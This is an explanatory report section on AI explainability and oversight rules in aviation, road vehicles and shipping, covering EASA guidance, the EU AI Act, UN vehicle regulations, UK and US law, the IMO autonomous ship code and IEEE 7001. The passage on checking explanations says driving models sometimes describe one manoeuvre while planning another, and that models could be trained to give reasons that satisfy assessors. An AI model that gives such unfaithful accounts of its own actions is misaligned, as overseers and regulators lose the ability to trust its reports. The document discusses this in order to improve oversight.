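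EASA classifies AI systems by how much authority they have. Level 1 systems assist a person, who still makes the decisions. A Level 1 tool might highlight two aircraft on converging paths and leave the controller to separate them. At Level 2, people and AI work as a team, and the system can carry out some decisions while a person directs or supervises it. Level 3 is advanced automation, in which the system acts with little or no supervision. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes EASA as saying that it also considers a system's effect on safety. A Level 1 tool that could cause a collision would therefore need stronger assurance than one that could only waste fuel.

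The concept paper covers explanations for operators under human factors. It covers explanations for engineers, authorities and accident investigators under AI assurance, and calls these "development & post-ops" explainability. Suppose a landing aid uses a neural network to find runways in camera images. A pilot on approach needs a short message, such as "runway not confirmed, sun glare", early enough to abandon the landing. An engineer needs to know before approval which parts of the images the network relies on, and an investigator needs the recorded images and outputs after an incident.

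A developer following EASA's approach would have to justify the two uses separately. Separate justification would suit a display like CW-Net's, whose labels helped engineers find faults but were too unreliable to inform a driver about the road.

EASA also wants evidence that doesn't depend on explanations. Its "learning assurance" covers the data, training and testing of a network, and developers need a safety assessment as well. In a 2026 discussion paper, EASA says the level of explanation should suit the safety and operational context. It also warns that having a human "in the loop" is not enough without training, clear responsibility, alerts and a way to override the system. The experiments on human oversight support this warning.

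The concept paper is guidance, and the binding rules are still to come. EASA's first formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, drafted in response to the AI Act. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* describes the proposal as preparation for Levels 1 and 2. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to connect these general specifications to the rules for each area of aviation.

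### The AI Act

Articles 13 and 14 of the EU's AI Act set the main duties on transparency and human oversight for high-risk systems. Under Article 13, the organisation that uses a system must be able to interpret its outputs and use them appropriately. The developer's instructions must cover matters such as accuracy, known risks and oversight measures. They must also describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its outputs, but only "where applicable". So an opaque system can apparently comply if its users can interpret its outputs in some other way.

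Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Supervisors must be able to understand a system's limits, monitor it, remain aware of automation bias, and override or stop it. These aims are sensible, but the law can't ensure that people achieve them. Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians heat maps that revealed a biased model's mistakes, and the clinicians still followed much of its bad advice.

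The Act also requires direct evidence of safety, including risk management, suitable training data, and appropriate levels of accuracy and robustness. It therefore requires both explanations and evidence. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring and managing road traffic, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

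Some systems will be exempt for longer. A company that lawfully sells one unit of a diagnostic device in July 2028 can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, even if their design hasn't changed.

A separate part of the Act leaves the requirements for vehicles and aircraft to the laws for each sector, so Articles 13 and 14 don't apply directly to a robotaxi or an autopilot. The Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new technical rules for those sectors. The European Union expects sector laws to include corresponding requirements "in due course", but it set a deadline of August 2028 for the new rules on machinery, which it moved to the same part of the Act in 2026.

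The 2026 changes also narrowed the definition of a safety component. An AI system that only assists users doesn't perform a safety function, but it still counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger people. A developer might describe an explanation screen as user assistance to avoid the stricter rules. That would be hard to defend if a pilot relied on the screen to decide when to intervene, because a false explanation could then cause an accident.

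Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives some people who are significantly affected by a decision the right to have the organisation that made it explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. This suits someone such as a rejected job applicant, who can challenge the decision afterwards. The right doesn't extend to AI that manages critical infrastructure, including road traffic, although the Act lists those systems as high-risk. Lawmakers relied on other protections for these systems, where the main danger is physical.

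### The UN rules for cars

In June 2026 the UN forum that sets international vehicle rules adopted two sets of rules for automated driving. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries where an authority approves a vehicle before sale. According to GlobalAutoRegs, which tracks vehicle rules, it covers cars, buses and lorries. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for both those countries and countries where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, such as the United States. A new UN regulation normally takes effect after governments have had six months to object, so No. 185 would take effect around the start of 2027.

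Both sets of rules are based mainly on the safety case. The law firm Sidley summarizes the January draft of the global regulation in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Under the draft, a manufacturer must run an audited safety management system, define the car's ODD and argue from evidence that the car poses no unreasonable risk. The evidence must include simulation, track tests and driving on real roads. After the car goes on sale, the manufacturer must monitor it and report safety problems to the authorities.

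The rules set few numerical limits. They require that the car's driving "shall not cause a collision", but set no maximum crash rate. Japan's representative told the UN forum that the rules rely more on the safety case, safety management and in-service reporting than on pass-or-fail tests, according to a record on GlobalAutoRegs. This allows different designs, but two authorities could reach different conclusions about the same car. China is writing a more detailed national regulation based on the draft, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

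A user who tries to switch the system on must get immediate feedback on whether it worked. This shows whether they or the system is driving, but not why the car later brakes. Under these rules, most explanation is between the manufacturer and the authorities.

The car must also record safety-related data in a standard format, and the manufacturer must supply information that helps others interpret the data. This requirement could be the most useful for learning from accidents, since investigators of the Uber and Cruise crashes relied on such records. But investigators would still depend partly on the manufacturer to explain the data.

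### How good is a careful driver?

The UN rules compare an automated car with a "competent and careful human driver". Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organisation, considers this idea useful but wants objective criteria for measuring it. The UK wants manufacturers to explain how they apply the comparison. Its proposal, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), allows more than one method, including comparison with a model driver.

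An earlier UN regulation on automated lane keeping gives an example of a model driver, which takes 0.4 seconds to recognise a risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. The braking then builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g. At 60 km/h, this driver needs a little over 40 metres to stop. If a stationary obstacle comes into view 50 metres ahead, the automated car should avoid it, because the model driver would. If the obstacle appears 30 metres ahead, both might be unable to stop in time.

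An assessor can run thousands of such tests without knowing why the car brakes. But the comparison's value depends on which scenes are chosen, and it doesn't help much with a tarpaulin over a trench, where the hard part is recognising the danger. The choice of method also matters, because a manufacturer could pick the one that suits its car. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UN's guidance on such questions was still in draft in autumn 2026, with a vote expected in March 2027.

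### Britain and the United States

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also uses a human driver as its standard. The government must publish safety principles designed to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to improve road safety overall. A vehicle must be able to drive itself safely and legally. The government planned to have the full system running in the second half of 2027, so these provisions are largely untested in practice.

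If the car needs its user to take over, it must warn them and give them time to respond. The warning must make clear that they have to drive, which is more urgent than explaining why. The Act is stricter about what companies tell the authorities. It criminalizes withholding safety information or giving false information in certain circumstances, and it provides for inspectors who investigate incidents without assigning blame. These powers address the kind of problem that arose when Cruise's first report omitted that its car had dragged a pedestrian.

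In the United States, manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal standards, and NHTSA can investigate or order a recall if a safety defect appears. According to Sidley, no federal regulation dealt specifically with the safety of automated driving as of March 2026. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in February, would clarify and expand NHTSA's authority. Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) reports that in June NHTSA published 14 rules that removed obsolete text from its vehicle standards. These changes don't add any evidence that automated cars are safe.

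The main federal source of information on automated driving is a 2021 order that requires companies to report certain crashes. In 2026, NHTSA sought approval to continue this reporting for three years with fewer requirements, according to a U.S. Department of Transportation notice. Consumer Reports wants companies to state in their crash reports whether the car had left its operational design domain (ODD), whether a system had failed and whether a remote assistant was involved. It also wants them to report miles driven, which are needed to calculate crash rates.

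US regulators could adopt the UN approach, and NHTSA asked for comments on it in its *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026). Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the text into its own law, although the rules may influence what American regulators accept as good evidence.

Consumer Reports wants independent experts to check any safety case, because otherwise the manufacturer alone would decide whether its car was safe enough. In its surveys, 68% of US adults wanted stricter safety standards for automated vehicles than for ordinary ones, and 79% supported a "vision test" to show that the cars can detect and respond to people and objects as well as a human driver. Support for the test suggests that people want proof of performance, but it doesn't show whether they would prefer this to an explanation.

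An independent check does not always make the evidence public. In April 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority approved Tesla's supervised driving system under a separate UN regulation on driver assistance. Popa reports that it then sealed its safety review at Tesla's request. The authority may have examined the evidence carefully, but outsiders cannot judge whether it did. An authority could protect a company's trade secrets and still publish its main reasons for an approval.

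### Remote masters at sea

In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, adopted a voluntary code for autonomous and remotely operated cargo ships, which took effect on 1 July. It covers cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more (U.S. Coast Guard, 2026). Under the code, these ships must be as safe as conventional ones, and designers must pay particular attention to risk assessment, cybersecurity and remote operations centres (IMO, *New international framework will regulate ships*, 2026). The IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030, to take effect in January 2032.

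The ship's master keeps overall responsibility at all times, even when working from an office on land. An IMO working group agreed in 2022 that the master should have the means to intervene when necessary. CNSS's *IMO Adopts World's First Regulatory Framework for Autonomous Ships* (2026) reports that the requirements for human operators also apply to those ashore. A master can't reasonably be responsible for a ship without knowing its current and planned actions, so the code seems to imply a need for explanations even where it doesn't require reasons.

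Live explanations could work better at sea than on the road. Two ships heading straight towards each other at 15 knots each take 20 minutes to close a gap of 10 nautical miles. A remote master has time to read about a planned starboard turn for an oncoming vessel and check it against the radar and the collision rules. The main risks are that the connection fails or that the ship hasn't detected the other vessel. If the ship hasn't detected it, nothing would prompt the master to check, so the master would need an independent view of the radar.

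### Grading transparency

The voluntary standard IEEE 7001, published in 2021, offers a way to specify how much a system should reveal. As Chance and colleagues describe it, the standard sets measurable and testable levels of transparency for five groups: users, the public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and other expert advisers. The levels run from 0 (no transparency) to 5.

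For users, Level 1 requires documents that explain how the system will behave in typical situations, and Level 2 adds interactive training. At Level 3, a user can ask the system why it has just done something and get a brief, immediate answer. At Level 4, they can ask what it would do in a different situation. Level 5 requires continuous explanations that adapt to the user's needs. For investigators, the levels concern records, which at the higher levels include the system's decisions and its reasons for them.

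A robotaxi company could aim for Level 1 for passengers and Level 5 for investigators. This would be reasonable for a car without a safety driver, because a passenger can do little with an explanation of why the car braked. Developers can use the standard to specify a new system's transparency or to assess an existing one.

The grades don't measure safety, and a higher one isn't always better for the recipient of the explanation. Continuous explanations at Level 5 could distract a safety driver who needed only Level 2 training. The standard defines transparency as honest information about causes, which rules out invented reasons. An assessor can easily check that a car answers a question, but needs intervention tests like those on driving models to check that the answer is true.

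### Should the law require machines to explain themselves?

Supporters of a legal duty to explain compare AI with people. In *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (2017), Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues argue that AI should generally have to explain a decision when the law would require a person to. For an explanation to be required, the decision must affect someone else, and there must be some value in knowing whether it was wrong and some reason to suspect an error. By this test, a car's operator wouldn't have to explain every ordinary stop, but would have to explain why the car had driven past a loading school bus.

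Such an explanation supports accountability by helping to establish whether the company, the assistant or someone else made the mistake. It also lets the people affected contest a decision. This is a strong argument for explanations in hiring or lending, because an unsuccessful applicant can correct a false fact and apply again. The argument is weaker for a car's emergency manoeuvre, which nobody can appeal before it happens, although an injured pedestrian may later need the reasons in court.

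Explanations can also help others learn from incidents. Winfield and Jirotka argued in *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017) that robots should carry the equivalent of a flight recorder to log their sensor readings and internal states. They did not treat explanations as a substitute for evidence that a system functions correctly. Chance and colleagues want explanations of decisions to supplement this evidence, with protection for trade secrets.

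The most direct case against a general duty to explain comes from medicine. In *Beware Explanations from AI in Health Care* (2021), Babic, Gerke and colleagues argue that explanations produced after a decision may give a misleading impression of understanding. They want regulators to focus on evidence that a system is safe and effective, such as clinical trials. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam reach a similar conclusion in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021) and recommend thorough validation instead.

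Explanations are hard to check, which is also a serious problem for road law. Driving models sometimes describe one manoeuvre and plan another. If a law required a sentence explaining each manoeuvre, assessors could accept thousands of plausible sentences without finding the mismatches. The law might even make mismatches harder to find, if companies responded by training their models to write reasons that satisfy assessors.

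Requiring explanations could also constrain design. In the ventilator study, the best readable model was much less accurate than the neural network, so a rule allowing only readable models would have excluded the network. Alex John London, who defended medicine's reliance on proven but unexplained treatments, warns that putting explainability before accuracy could harm patients. Rudin has proposed a narrower rule, which would ban an opaque model from certain high-stakes decisions only if an interpretable one performed equally well. Regulators would still need to know how hard the developer had looked for such a model.

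Evidence about outcomes and processes has its own weaknesses. Deaths are too rare for a new car's record to show quickly that it is safe, and a company can write a safety case that omits a hazard. Regulators therefore have much better reason to rely on this evidence when independent experts can inspect it and companies must report what happens later. Explaining a single failure can still expose a flaw that doesn't show up in the statistics, so there is good reason to require detailed records even for cars that give passengers no explanations.

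Regulators have a stronger reason to require live explanations where a company relies on a person to prevent accidents. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) argues that people often can't provide the oversight policies expect of them, and that institutions should show a proposed form of oversight works before relying on it. A regulator could similarly require a robotaxi company to insert dangerous plans into its remote assistants' queue and report how many the assistants refuse, with and without explanations. The first version of the UN rules apparently leaves remote assistance for later, according to a summary of the draft guidance on GlobalAutoRegs. The next amendments could include such a test, and GlobalAutoRegs says final proposals for them are due by January 2029.
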